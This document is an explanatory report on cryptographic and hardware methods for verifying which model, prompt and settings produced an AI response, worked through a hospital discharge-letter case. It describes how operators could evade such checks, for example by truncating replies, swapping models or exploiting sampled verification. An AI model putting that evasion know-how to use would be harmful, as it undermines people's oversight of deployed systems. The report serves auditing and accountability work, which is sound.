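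Suppose the verifier picks the random numbers 2 and 3. It uses 2 to mix the rows, with factors 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, and uses 3 to mix the columns, with factors 1 − 3 = −2 and 3:

- The rows of C mix to −1 × (19, 22) + 2 × (43, 50) = (67, 78), and those two numbers then mix to −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100.
- The rows of A mix to −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6).
- The columns of B mix to −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10).

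If C is the product of A and B, then 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must be 100, as it is. To prove this without revealing the matrices, the operator draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line 5 + k goes through 5 and 6 at k = 0 and 1, and 8 + 2k goes through 8 and 10. Their product is

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

and the two terms of the sum are g(0) = 40 and g(1) = 60. The exchange then goes as follows:

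1. The operator sends the coefficients 40, 18 and 2.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The operator proves from its commitments that the two lines have the values 9 and 16 at k = 4.
5. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

If the operator had reported 51 instead of 50, the mixture of C would be 106 instead of 100, and the operator would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 43 + 18k + 2k². At k = 4 this polynomial gives 147, but the committed matrices give 9 × 16 = 144, so the verifier would reject the polynomial. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two points, so with a random k the verifier would miss the false value with probability at most 2/p.

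Each round halves the number of terms, so a longer sum takes more rounds. A sum of 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 8,192, takes 13 rounds. Solberg gives a general bound for n rounds with polynomials of degree d, where a false claim goes undetected with probability at most nd divided by the size of the field. Here this bound is 26/2¹²⁴.

The value 16 comes from the commitment to the weights. The value 9 is a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The operator proves that claim in the same way, then works back through the network to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

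Other proof systems express the whole computation as a list of equations, called constraints. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reduces the number of constraints needed to multiply an *a* × *n* input matrix by an *n* × *b* weight matrix. The number grows with *an* + *nb*, whereas checking every multiplication would take *anb* constraints. For 1,000 tokens and a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, that is about 31 million constraints instead of 26 billion, apart from a constant factor. The system can also reuse its proof about the weight matrix for later inputs.

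### Looking up the non-linear steps

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that are hard to express with additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Proof systems put all valid pairs of input and output in a fixed table, and the operator proves that every pair it used is in that table. A tiny table for ReLU would contain (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

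Solberg uses a method called *LogUp*. It first combines each pair into one number, input + β × output, where β is random. With β = 10, the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. Suppose the network used (−2, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. The operator commits to these counts, and the verifier then picks a random Z, say 31, and compares two sums of fractions:

- From the pairs used: 1/(31 + 2) + 1/(31 − 11) + 1/(31 − 11) = 1/33 + 1/20 + 1/20
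- From the table and the counts: 1/(31 + 2) + 2/(31 − 11) = 1/33 + 2/20

The sums are equal. If the operator had claimed that ReLU turns −2 into 1, the pair would combine to −2 + 10 = 8 and add the fraction 1/(Z − 8). No row of the table produces that fraction, so the sums would differ for almost every Z, whatever counts the operator committed to.

The method can fail in a small field, because p copies of the same fraction add up to zero. With p at about 2.13 billion, an operator could use a false pair that many times and cancel out its contribution to the sum. That many uses is realistic, since a 16,384-token proof in Sable needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg splits the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and keeps separate counts for each batch, so a false pair can't appear often enough in any batch to cancel out.

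Lookups can also enforce rounding. To prove that 1,000 divided by 64 rounds to 16, the operator shows that 1,000 = 16 × 64 − 24 and that −24 is in a table of permitted remainders from −32 to 31. Without that limit, the operator could claim a result of 0 with a remainder of 1,000.

### Removing the live exchange

So far, the verifier has had to choose random numbers while exchanging messages with the operator. With the *Fiat–Shamir* method, the operator instead computes each number by hashing the statement, the commitments and everything it has sent so far. If the operator changes 50 to 51, the hash changes, and so do the numbers used to test the answer.

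The operator can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it at any time, including an investigator who arrives later. A recording of a live exchange would convince only the person who chose the random numbers, because anyone else would have to trust that the two participants hadn't agreed on them beforehand.

However, a dishonest operator can now retry in private until the hashes happen to let a false proof pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Qε. Solberg puts ε at 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable. Even after 2⁶⁰ attempts, about a billion billion, the chance would be below one in eight trillion.

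To verify a proof, the investigator's software does the following:

1. It obtains the commitment and the fixed tables from a source other than the operator.
2. It converts the prompt and the response into tokens.
3. It recomputes every random number by hashing.
4. It checks each round of sumcheck and the sums for the lookups.
5. It checks the opened values against the commitments.

Checking the proof requires neither the weights nor a GPU. Solberg insists that the tables, like the weights, come from an independent source, because an operator that supplies its own ReLU table can include a false row.

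### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

*Completeness* means that an honest operator can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Real systems can fall slightly short of this. Solberg's integer model is undefined when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, and the proving software then stops. A missing proof is therefore suspicious but doesn't establish fraud. With an open-weight model, the investigator can run the integer model on the same notes and check whether a value leaves its range.

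*Soundness* means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. This is too weak for inference because a short digest has countless possible inputs. For any letter, some set of numbers almost certainly matches the commitment and yields that letter, although nobody could find it. Song therefore requires *knowledge soundness*, which means that an operator who can produce an accepted proof must hold a suitable set of numbers. This is why the statement at the start of this section includes the word "knows".

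*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The formal test is whether someone without the secret could produce messages that look just like the real ones. The sumcheck example fails this test because the opened value, 16, is a sum of the four numbers in B, each multiplied by a number the verifier knows. This gives the verifier one equation with four unknowns, so four proofs with different random numbers would normally let the verifier work out all four weights.

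Sable has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it is complete and sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals parts of the encoded weights at 153 random positions. Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a client would have half of the encoding, which is enough to reconstruct every weight. This would not harm the hospital, because its weights are public. But each proof also reveals intermediate values computed from a patient's notes, so only someone entitled to read the notes should receive the proof.

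Zero-knowledge systems hide such values behind random masks. In the sumcheck example, the operator could first commit to a random polynomial, such as s(k) = 7 + 5k + 11k², and announce that s(0) + s(1) = 30. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 3, and the operator sends

g(k) + 3s(k) = 61 + 33k + 35k²

Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 190, which is 100 + 3 × 30, so the check still works. The coefficients 40, 18 and 2 no longer appear, and a verifier who doesn't know s can't recover them. The opened values also need their own masks.

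Song shows that using new masks for each proof doesn't protect the weights if the proofs keep publicly opening the same encoded copy. FlashProve, a zero-knowledge prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026, limits how often an operator can reuse its commitment. The operator has to prepare the model again after about 16 million requests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The article also says that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and that the time taken to produce a proof might leak something about the weights.

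Even a failure to produce a proof can leak information if the failure depends on hidden values. Song calculates that if proofs failed this way for one honest response in a million, someone who sent about a million requests could learn something from the failures.

Mathematical guarantees also apply to a protocol as written, and a program may differ from it. FlashProve's developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a mathematical proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so a person has to compare them.

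### What the statement has to include

A sound proof covers only what its statement includes. Song gives the fullest list of what a configuration contains, with 14 entries. The next table groups these entries and shows, for each group, what an operator could do if the statement omitted it.

| Part of the configuration | If the statement leaves it out, the operator could |
|---|---|
| Weights and number formats | Use another model or the 4-bit copy |
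| The network's structure | Skip some layers |
| Tokenizer and input preparation | Prove a result for tokens that don't match the notes |
| Chat template | Place the ward's notes where instructions belong |
| System prompt and other hidden text | Delete the line about stopped drugs |
| Sampling rule and the key for its random numbers | Pick whichever likely token it prefers |
| Rules for structured output | Ignore the required format |
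| Stopping rule | Cut the letter short |
| Cost table, error limits and supported features | Decide afterwards which errors count |

This list omits two fields of the hospital's twelve-field record, the serving software and the hardware, because they don't matter to the proof as long as the result follows from the committed rule. The content filter and laboratory tool still need separate evidence. Song excludes text from other models, such as an external filter, unless the operator commits to those models too. The proof can show that the model received a certain laboratory result, but not that the result was correct.

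Leaving the system prompt unchecked can make a proof almost useless. If the hospital commits only to the weights and may keep the prompt secret, the proof shows only that some prompt makes these weights write this letter. A prompt that contains the letter and an instruction to copy it would probably be enough. Solberg's solution gives the verifier the complete text that the model read, including the system prompt. Song's includes the prompt in the published commitment and checks it inside the proof, so a company can keep the wording secret but can't change it unnoticed. With either method, a proof for the shortened prompt of 11 March would not pass as one for the approved prompt.

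The tokenizer and template need the same care, because the proof uses token numbers instead of words. Solberg has the verifier itself convert the text to token numbers. Song's rules also prevent ordinary text from becoming a control marker, so a sentence typed into the patient's notes can't be read as the start of a new instruction.

At any temperature above zero, the statement has to fix the random choices. Solberg's integer model gives each token a whole-number weight and uses the seed to pick a point between zero and the total weight. Suppose "stop" has a weight of 3,000 and "continue" has 1,000. A random fraction of 0.8 gives the point 3,200 out of 4,000, which is above 3,000, so the model writes "continue". If the hospital could choose the seed, it would need four tries on average to get that word. Sable therefore derives the seed from a hash of the client's nonce, the weight commitment,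 the prompt and the sampling settings. An operator could still refuse to answer until a new nonce gave a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

The proof also needs a rule for where the response stops, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the approved configuration produces "Continue the blood thinner until discharge, then stop" and the hospital sends only "Continue the blood thinner". The model did produce every word sent, so a proof that checks only the words would succeed even though the instruction to stop is missing. Solberg's statement requires the response to end either with a token that marks the end of the answer or at an agreed maximum length, with no end token before that point. According to Solberg, FlashProve has no such rule, so a truncated reply passes as a complete one. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling.

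A statement can name every item and still allow some errors. Song's design keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves only a random sample of its computation, so its statement is that the share of bad work is below a published limit. At the default limit of one half, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Tightening the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Even the tighter limit would not settle the hospital's case, because the word "continue" is only about 0.2% of a 500-token summary. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from its guarantee. Solberg's statement covers every token, so a single altered word would make it false.

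## What proofs of inference cost and cover today

For most of their short history, proofs of inference took too much computation to be practical for a model like the hospital's. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes. Solberg gives the time as 803 seconds on an A100 GPU. In one pass the model reads a text and predicts the next token, so proving each token of a 500-token letter separately would have taken the hospital more than four days.

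Newer systems wait until the reply is complete and prove the whole sequence at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) did this for two small models on ordinary processors. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 86 a minute for a Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters). Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines allowed it to reach 1,855 tokens a minute. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 500-token summary would take about six minutes, and that Gemma model is 120 times smaller than the hospital's.

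Other recent work is on an even smaller scale. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and hides the weights. On one processor, proving a single layer with a width of 128 (the number of values that represent each token) took 94 seconds. At a width of 256, proving the complete layer needed more than the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. The hospital's model has 64 layers and a width of about 5,000.

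### Three systems for large models

Sable is the closest match to the hospital's case. Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, tested it on all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, using one 96 GB NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The prices below assume a rental rate of $2.50 an hour.

| What one proof covers | Proving time | Price | Proof size | Time to check on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 6.4 cents | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
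| Four such requests | 253 seconds | 4.4 cents each | 239 MiB | 27 seconds |
| One request of 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 28 cents | 346 MiB | 40 seconds |

The token counts include the prompt and the response. Solberg used random tokens as prompts and had the model generate only 16 tokens after each, but the work depends on the total length of the text, not its content. A prompt of real text took the same time to within a quarter of a second. The times exclude about 24 minutes of one-time preparation on each new machine.

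Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model and hides its weights. Anthropic's researchers worked with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare to test it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 17 billion. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, according to Help Net Security. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a client can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread. In a comparison by Anthropic, reported by Infobae, the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

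FlashProve is fast, but Solberg explains that by default a proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but under a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic measured no difference in speed between the two settings, so the looser rule matters more than the extra work.

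The hospital couldn't use FlashProve as it stands. The hospital's system prompt, the patient's notes and the letter would together have to fit in 1,024 tokens. FlashProve also requires a mixture-of-experts model, but the hospital's 32-billion-parameter model, if it resembles Qwen2.5-32B, uses all of its parameters for every token.

A start-up called Attestable claims the best combination of speed and proof size. In August 2026 it announced $20 million of funding and published results for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists the speeds as 53 tokens a second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four sequences of 4,000, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB that each take less than a second to check. Sable reaches about 41 and 65 tokens a second on similar workloads, so the claimed speed is plausible. The small proofs would be a bigger advance than the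 speed, since Sable's are at least 30 times as large.

Attestable calls these "alpha results". Its launch post describes practical zero-knowledge proofs as a solved problem, while its technical post mentions a 16,000-token limit and integer arithmetic for the matrix products. The company didn't name its proof system or publish the details cryptographers would need to assess its security. As of 12 August, it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat its tests. Infobae reported in November that the code was still unpublished.

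### Comparing the figures

The next table compares these systems with FlashProve-Next, Song's design for proving a random sample of the ordinary computation. The developers reported all the results.

| System | Model and hardware | Amount proved and time | Proof size and checking time | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 270M, processors only | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds to check | Tested only on very small models |
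| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB, 19 seconds | Doesn't hide weights or intermediate values |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds | 19 MB, 17 to 21 seconds | Random sampling, the end of the reply and, by default, all but one token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 16,000 tokens at 53 a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, under 1 second | Security claims that outsiders can't check |
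| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, one RTX 6000D | 153 samples in 450 seconds | 8 MiB, 10 milliseconds for one kind of statement | Just under half of the work may be wrong |

The third column is not a sound basis for ranking the systems, because the hardware and models differ. CPUs and GPUs differ greatly in speed, as do two generations of GPU. DeepProve's tokens come from a model with 124 million parameters, and Sable's from one with 32 billion. The proofs also establish different things, from one token to a complete reply.

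Solberg adjusts for size by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM,

803 seconds ÷ (13 billion × 2,048) ≈ 30 trillionths of a second

The same calculation gives 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B and 0.56 for FlashProve on Maverick, counting only the parameters Maverick uses for each token. By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM. Part of the speedup comes from Sable's GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100, and part from leaving out zero knowledge, which zkLLM provides. FlashProve matches Sable's speed while providing zero knowledge, but its requests were short, which avoids the work that grows fastest with length.

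Multiples such as "50 times as long as the answer" are even harder to compare, because the time the answer takes depends on the software, the task and how busy the server is. Sable takes 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving software when the model reads about 4,000 tokens and writes 16, and about 90 times as long as the widely used SGLang software running an 8-bit version of the model. These multiples are high partly because the model is mostly reading, which is much faster than writing. If the hospital's server wrote one 500-token letter at a time, at the 27.5 tokens a second that Solberg measured, the letter would take about 19 seconds and the proof only about five times as long. A busy server that writes many letters at once uses far less GPU time on each, which raises the multiple towards 40. FlashProve's multiple of 72 to 94 compares the GPU time for the proof with the GPU time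 that eight H100s use to read prompts.

### Where the time and memory go

Xia and colleagues measured six *provers*, the programs that produce the proofs, and found that the most resource-intensive operation varies with the proof system and the length of the input.

Some of the work of proving barely grows with the input. Every proof must show that the computation used the committed weights. In tests of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small adapter while the main weights stay fixed, this part took nearly as much work for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew. Similarly, in Sable's results, one proof for four requests took 2.74 times as long as a proof for one, because the four requests shared the work on the weights.

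A single long request benefits less. In the model's *attention* step, each token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of token pairs. One sequence of 16,384 tokens has four times as many pairs as the same number of tokens split into four sequences of 4,096, and its proof took 1.57 times as long.

Some proofs cannot run because they need more memory than the hardware has. Xia and colleagues found that proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time and then frees the memory. Sable also works layer by layer, and recomputes many values instead of storing them. Even so, the 16,384-token proof needed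 72 gibibytes on the GPU and 175 on the host computer. The GPU ran out of memory when Solberg tried a sequence of 32,000 tokens, and again with eight sequences of 4,096 tokens together.

Specialized chips may eventually help, but there is little evidence. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs for accelerating proofs, and only three had results for machine learning, all on convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Most designs speed up one operation, and another then becomes the slowest. GPUs do most of their AI work in circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication, which no prover used until very recently.

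### Proving an integer model or the model as served

Sable and FlashProve both prove inference on an integer model, while most operators serve a 16-bit one. In FlashProve's tests, Anthropic compared 192 replies that ordinary software had generated with floating-point arithmetic against the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position. Even a good conversion would be expected to produce this result. Solberg cites disagreement on 6.8% of tokens in one of Anthropic's text sets. If each token of a 500-token letter had that chance of differing, the chance of a complete match would be less than one in a trillion. An honest operator that serves the 16-bit model therefore can't prove its replies exactly.

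Solberg accepts this and requires the operator to serve the integer model. A comparison of three versions of Qwen2.5-32B shows that the integer model is somewhat less accurate. FP8 is a common 8-bit floating-point format.

| | 16-bit original | FP8 | Sable's integer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same most likely token as the original | – | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| Increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error | – | 0.7% | 8.3% |
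| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

The test scores fall by about a point, which many users would accept, although FP8 lowers them much less. Behaviour can also change in ways that the scores don't measure. With Qwen3-32B, the integer version began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. None of these tests involves medical letters, so the hospital would have to repeat its own trials with physicians before switching.

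Solberg traced about a third of the lost accuracy to the 8-bit numbers used in the attention step. Storing them in 12 bits would recover that third but add an estimated 30% to proving time for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. The integer model is otherwise practical to serve. It generates text slightly faster than the FP8 version when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests together, it reaches 79% of the FP8 speed, but users wait 2.7 times as long for the first word.

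Song objects to the whole approach because a provider with highly tuned software won't replace it with a slower, less accurate model for the sake of a proof, and if it keeps the original, its honest replies will fail verification. FlashProve-Next instead leaves the serving software unchanged and records its intermediate results. After the reply finishes, the program commits to those results, and a hash determines which pieces of the computation to prove.

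For each chosen piece, the proof starts from the inputs that the server recorded, repeats that one step, and checks that the recorded result lies within a rounding tolerance. For example, if the server recorded 4.02, the repeated step gives 4.00, and the tolerance is 0.03, the piece passes. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, small differences can't build up from layer to layer as they do between two complete runs. Song tested the tolerances on about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation from five models, and none failed.

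In return, the proof by default allows up to half of the work to be wrong, a limit Song chose for economic reasons. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece of the work wrong, and compressing all the matrix products made 68% of the work fail, so the checks would expose both. They would probably also catch the hospital's 4-bit copy.

Song acknowledges that some shortcuts that save a lot of computation would still pass the checks. A provider could erase the earlier part of a conversation from the sixth layer of an 80-layer model onwards, which would save about 92% of the computation for that part. Song estimates that the checks would count only about 4% of the work as bad. Nobody has measured how this would affect the quality of the answers, and Song considers it too exotic to defend against. A provider could also ignore earlier words that receive very little attention.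 In a test on Qwen3-4B where the checks looked only at the attention step's outputs, this saved 12–15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The evidence for FlashProve-Next is also much smaller in scale than that for Sable. The 450-second result is for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used 153 samples with a random seed supplied from outside. The version that anyone can verify without such a seed needs 315 samples. A trial with a 30-billion-parameter model proved one part of the full statement and left the weights it used public.

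Solberg's approach is better for a case like the hospital's, where a single word matters and the weights are public. Song's is aimed at companies that sell access to secret models and might otherwise offer no proof at all, but it still has to work at full scale.

### The hospital's proving bill

Suppose the hospital switches to Sable's integer model and handles 2,000 requests a day, each 4,096 tokens long including the patient's notes. Proving every response one at a time would need

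2,000 × 92.5 seconds = 185,000 seconds of GPU time

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the work would keep about 2.1 GPUs running continuously. In practice, the hospital would need three, in addition to the ones that generate the letters. At 6.4 cents each, the proofs would cost about $128 a day, or $47,000 a year.

| | Every response, one at a time | Every response, in groups of four | A random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
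| Proofs a day | 2,000 | 500 | 20 |
| GPU time a day | 51 hours | 35 hours | 31 minutes |
| Price a day | $128 | $88 | $1.28 |
| New proof files a day | 283 GB | 125 GB | 2.8 GB |

Grouping saves about a third, but anyone who checks a group's proof also sees values computed from all four patients' notes. Switching to Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, would raise the daily price to about $169 because it took 122 seconds per request.

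Storage might be a bigger problem for the hospital than the GPU bill. Keeping a separate proof for each request would take about 100 terabytes a year, and checking them all would take one processor core more than ten hours a day.

Proving a random 1% of the letters, or 20 a day, costs almost nothing and still deters widespread cheating. If another model had written 1% of the letters, the proofs would have an 18% chance of including at least one of those letters on any given day and a 95% chance over 15 days. As with recomputation, someone outside the hospital has to choose the 20 letters after the receipts exist.

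The letter of 19 March would have had only a 1% chance of being in that sample. However, if the hospital keeps the request and response tokens, the nonce and the sampling settings, it can prove any letter later, when somebody asks, for 6.4 cents and a minute and a half of work. In May the investigator could request a proof for the summary about the blood thinner. This works only if the hospital was already serving the integer model in March. A letter from the 16-bit version would almost certainly fail, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

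An investigator who has a suitable GPU might not need the proof. The weights are public and the integer arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so the investigator can run the model over the notes and the letter and look for an exact match. Solberg's software does an equivalent amount of work in about two seconds. A Sable proof is more useful when the people checking lack the hardware, or when many people have to check the same letter.

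Sable doesn't hide weights, so it suits models that others can rerun, but proofs are most useful for secret models. For those, FlashProve is the most developed option with published code.

### How far the word "immature" applies

Proofs are now fast enough for some uses. Waiting a minute and a half is acceptable for a letter that a physician will read later that day, or for one disputed answer. It is too long for a chatbot that has to prove each reply before showing it. Proving every reply would also be too expensive for a large provider. At FlashProve's measured overhead, a company with 1,000 busy GPUs would need more than 70,000 additional GPUs to generate the proofs.

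Context length remains a serious limit. The longest tests here cover about 16,000 tokens, and FlashProve stops at 1,024. Gemma 4 31B, the model in Attestable's tests, accepts up to 256,000. A discharge summary based on a short stay would fit in 16,000 tokens, but one based on months of notes might not.

FlashProve shows that a proof can hide the weights of a very large model, which is a real advance since 2024. Sable does not yet hide them. Song also aims to hide the model's layout, but leaves part of that for future work. Its zero-knowledge argument for the fast version, which produced the 450-second result, is also unfinished.

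Proofs for tools and agents are further behind. An agent may call the model dozens of times during a task and read the result of a search or a program after each call. Proving 50 calls of 16,384 tokens each with Sable would take about five and a half hours of GPU time and cost $14, and the tools' results would still need separate evidence. Song's design does link the turns of a conversation and the tool calls in it. The tests of Gailly and colleagues' system and of zkAgent, another whole-reply system, covered only very small models.

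Independent review of the large systems has barely begun. DeepProve appears at CCS 2026, a leading security conference, and Wang's paper at a smaller one. Sable and FlashProve-Next are preprints with public code, and FlashProve-Next has a single author. FlashProve's code is also public, and its developers wrote a second, slower checking program in Lean. Lean guarantees that this program accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The fast program that people would use has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Xia and colleagues ran provers themselves, but the speeds in their survey for DeepProve and Attestable come from the developers.

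Proofs of inference are least mature in production use. Anthropic's code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact, and Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic would add it to its commercial Claude services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that no other laboratory plans to adopt it. A hospital that wanted proofs now would have to install research software such as Sable, retest its model in integer form, and find a cryptographer to review the result.

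## Choosing the evidence for a given deployment

Most questions about a configuration can be answered with less work than a cryptographic proof requires. The hospital can find out whether last night's update changed its prompt by comparing two digests. An investigator who distrusts the hospital can't rely on those digests, but can rerun the model on the disputed notes in a few seconds of GPU time if the hospital kept the right records. Trusted hardware and proofs are worth using only when someone can explain why the simpler methods fail.

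### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the claim. The verifier may need to know what was present at startup, whether it stayed the same, or what produced one particular response.
2. Name who might be wrong or dishonest, and from what date.
3. Ask whether the verifier may hold the weights, the prompts and the users' requests.
4. Ask how long the evidence has to last.
5. Take the cheapest evidence that answers the question.

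The date in step 2 can save a lot of money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence about AI agents from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it withstands. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0. A log that the operator controls gets 1, because the operator can rewrite it but the agent can't. Records get 2 if an outside witness holds their Merkle root, because any later change would be detectable. Records get 3 only if nobody could have falsified them when they were written, which takes a TEE or a proof.

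If the hospital was honest on 19 March and had a reason to lie only after the bleed, Grade 2 is enough, because the receipt was already outside the hospital by then. Grade 3 is necessary only if the hospital might already have been cheating in March.

The next table gives the cheapest adequate evidence for each claim and situation of trust.

| The verifier needs to know | Honest operator, possible mistakes | Possible intruder or disloyal employee | Possibly dishonest operator, weights and prompts available | Possibly dishonest operator, weights secret |
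|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was present at startup | Digests of every part | Measured boot or a TEE | TEE at an independent host, checked against digests the verifier computes | TEE at an independent host, checked against digests from an auditor |
| Whether it stayed the same | Repeated digests of the live settings and files | TEE whose software allows no live edits | Recomputation of a random sample of responses | TEE at an independent host, with no live edits |
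| What produced this response | Receipt | Receipt signed with a key inside a TEE | Recomputation of the response | Signed response from a TEE at an independent host, or a proof if the model and text fit |

The last two columns specify an independent host because an operator with physical access to a current server can forge its attestation. The random sample is a practical substitute for proof that nothing changed, but it can miss a brief change.

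Unforgeable evidence may still cover too little. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company whose program took digests of public web pages but stopped at its reading limit of 8,388,608 bytes at 74 addresses. Each digest was correct for the part the program had read, and no signature or TEE would have revealed that the rest was missing. They recommend that every record state whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out and why. The hospital's record should therefore list the backup machine and the vendor's filter as exclusions if it doesn't measure them.

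### The hospital checks its own system

When the hospital looks for accidental changes, it is both operator and verifier, and nobody gains by lying, so local measurements are enough. A program can hash the live prompt and settings every minute and the weight files every night, on both the main and backup machines. If a change triggers an alert, someone other than the person who made the change should review it. Staff can check the vendor's filter each day with test notes.

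A TEE would add cost to protect against people nobody suspects in this case. The hospital should still have an outside service timestamp its daily receipts, and it should keep the requests, response tokens and random seeds. It doesn't need the timestamps or these records to detect drift, but they cost little to save and can't be created honestly after a patient has been harmed.

The answer changes if an administrator might hide an edit, because the measuring program then has to run where they can't alter it. It also changes if an insurer or court will rely on the results, since the hospital then has an interest in what they show.

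### The hospital buys from a vendor with secret weights

Suppose the hospital instead buys its drafts from a vendor that keeps its model's weights secret. The hospital wants each draft to come from the model its physicians tested, but the vendor could save money by substituting a cheaper one. The best practical evidence would be a signature on every response, made by a TEE at an independent data centre, with measurements that cover the weights, system prompt and sampling settings.

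The hospital probably can't buy this from a large provider. Ansari found in September 2026 that none of AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offers a certificate that ties each output to the weights behind it. AWS and Google rent out protected machines, but they don't offer customers inference inside one through their hosted-model services. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' intermediate reasoning. Those signatures let the provider recognise its own text when a customer sends it back, but they don't show an outsider which weights produced the final answer.

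For now, the hospital should rely on a contract and its own tests. The contract should name a dated version, require notice of changes, and let an independent auditor recompute a random sample of the hospital's real requests. The right to audit matters most, because it gives the vendor a reason not to substitute models. Between audits, the hospital can send fingerprint questions and test notes about stopped drugs through the same account as its ordinary requests.

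It should also keep its own copies of everything it sends and receives. According to Ansari, OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so the logs from 19 March would normally be gone by the time an investigator asked for them in May.

This arrangement is acceptable while a physician reads every draft and the hospital makes no promise about which weights wrote it. It would be too weak if letters went out unread. A vendor that signed its responses as described above would be worth paying more for. If an open-weight model wrote equally good summaries, the hospital could switch to it and recompute its outputs without anyone's permission. A proof that hides the weights could also show which weights ran, but FlashProve can't yet handle most patients' notes.

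### A regulator compares the deployed model with the audited one

A regulator that approved a model in January may want to know in June whether hospitals are getting the same one. During the audit, the auditor should therefore take digests of the complete configuration and give them to the regulator, so that the company can't later choose which files count as the audited version.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends the same separation for public agencies. An agency that keeps its own list of approved digests has a conflict of interest, so an independent body should hold the list. The agency signs the list when it adopts the policy and enters the list in a public log, so it can't quietly redefine "approved" after a complaint. The paper also suggests matching the effort to the stakes, with lighter evidence for small grants and full attestation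 for large ones.

The regulator should then require attested serving at an independent host, and recompute a random sample of responses from customers' receipts. Attestation covers the service between samples, and recomputation doesn't depend on trusting the chip maker.

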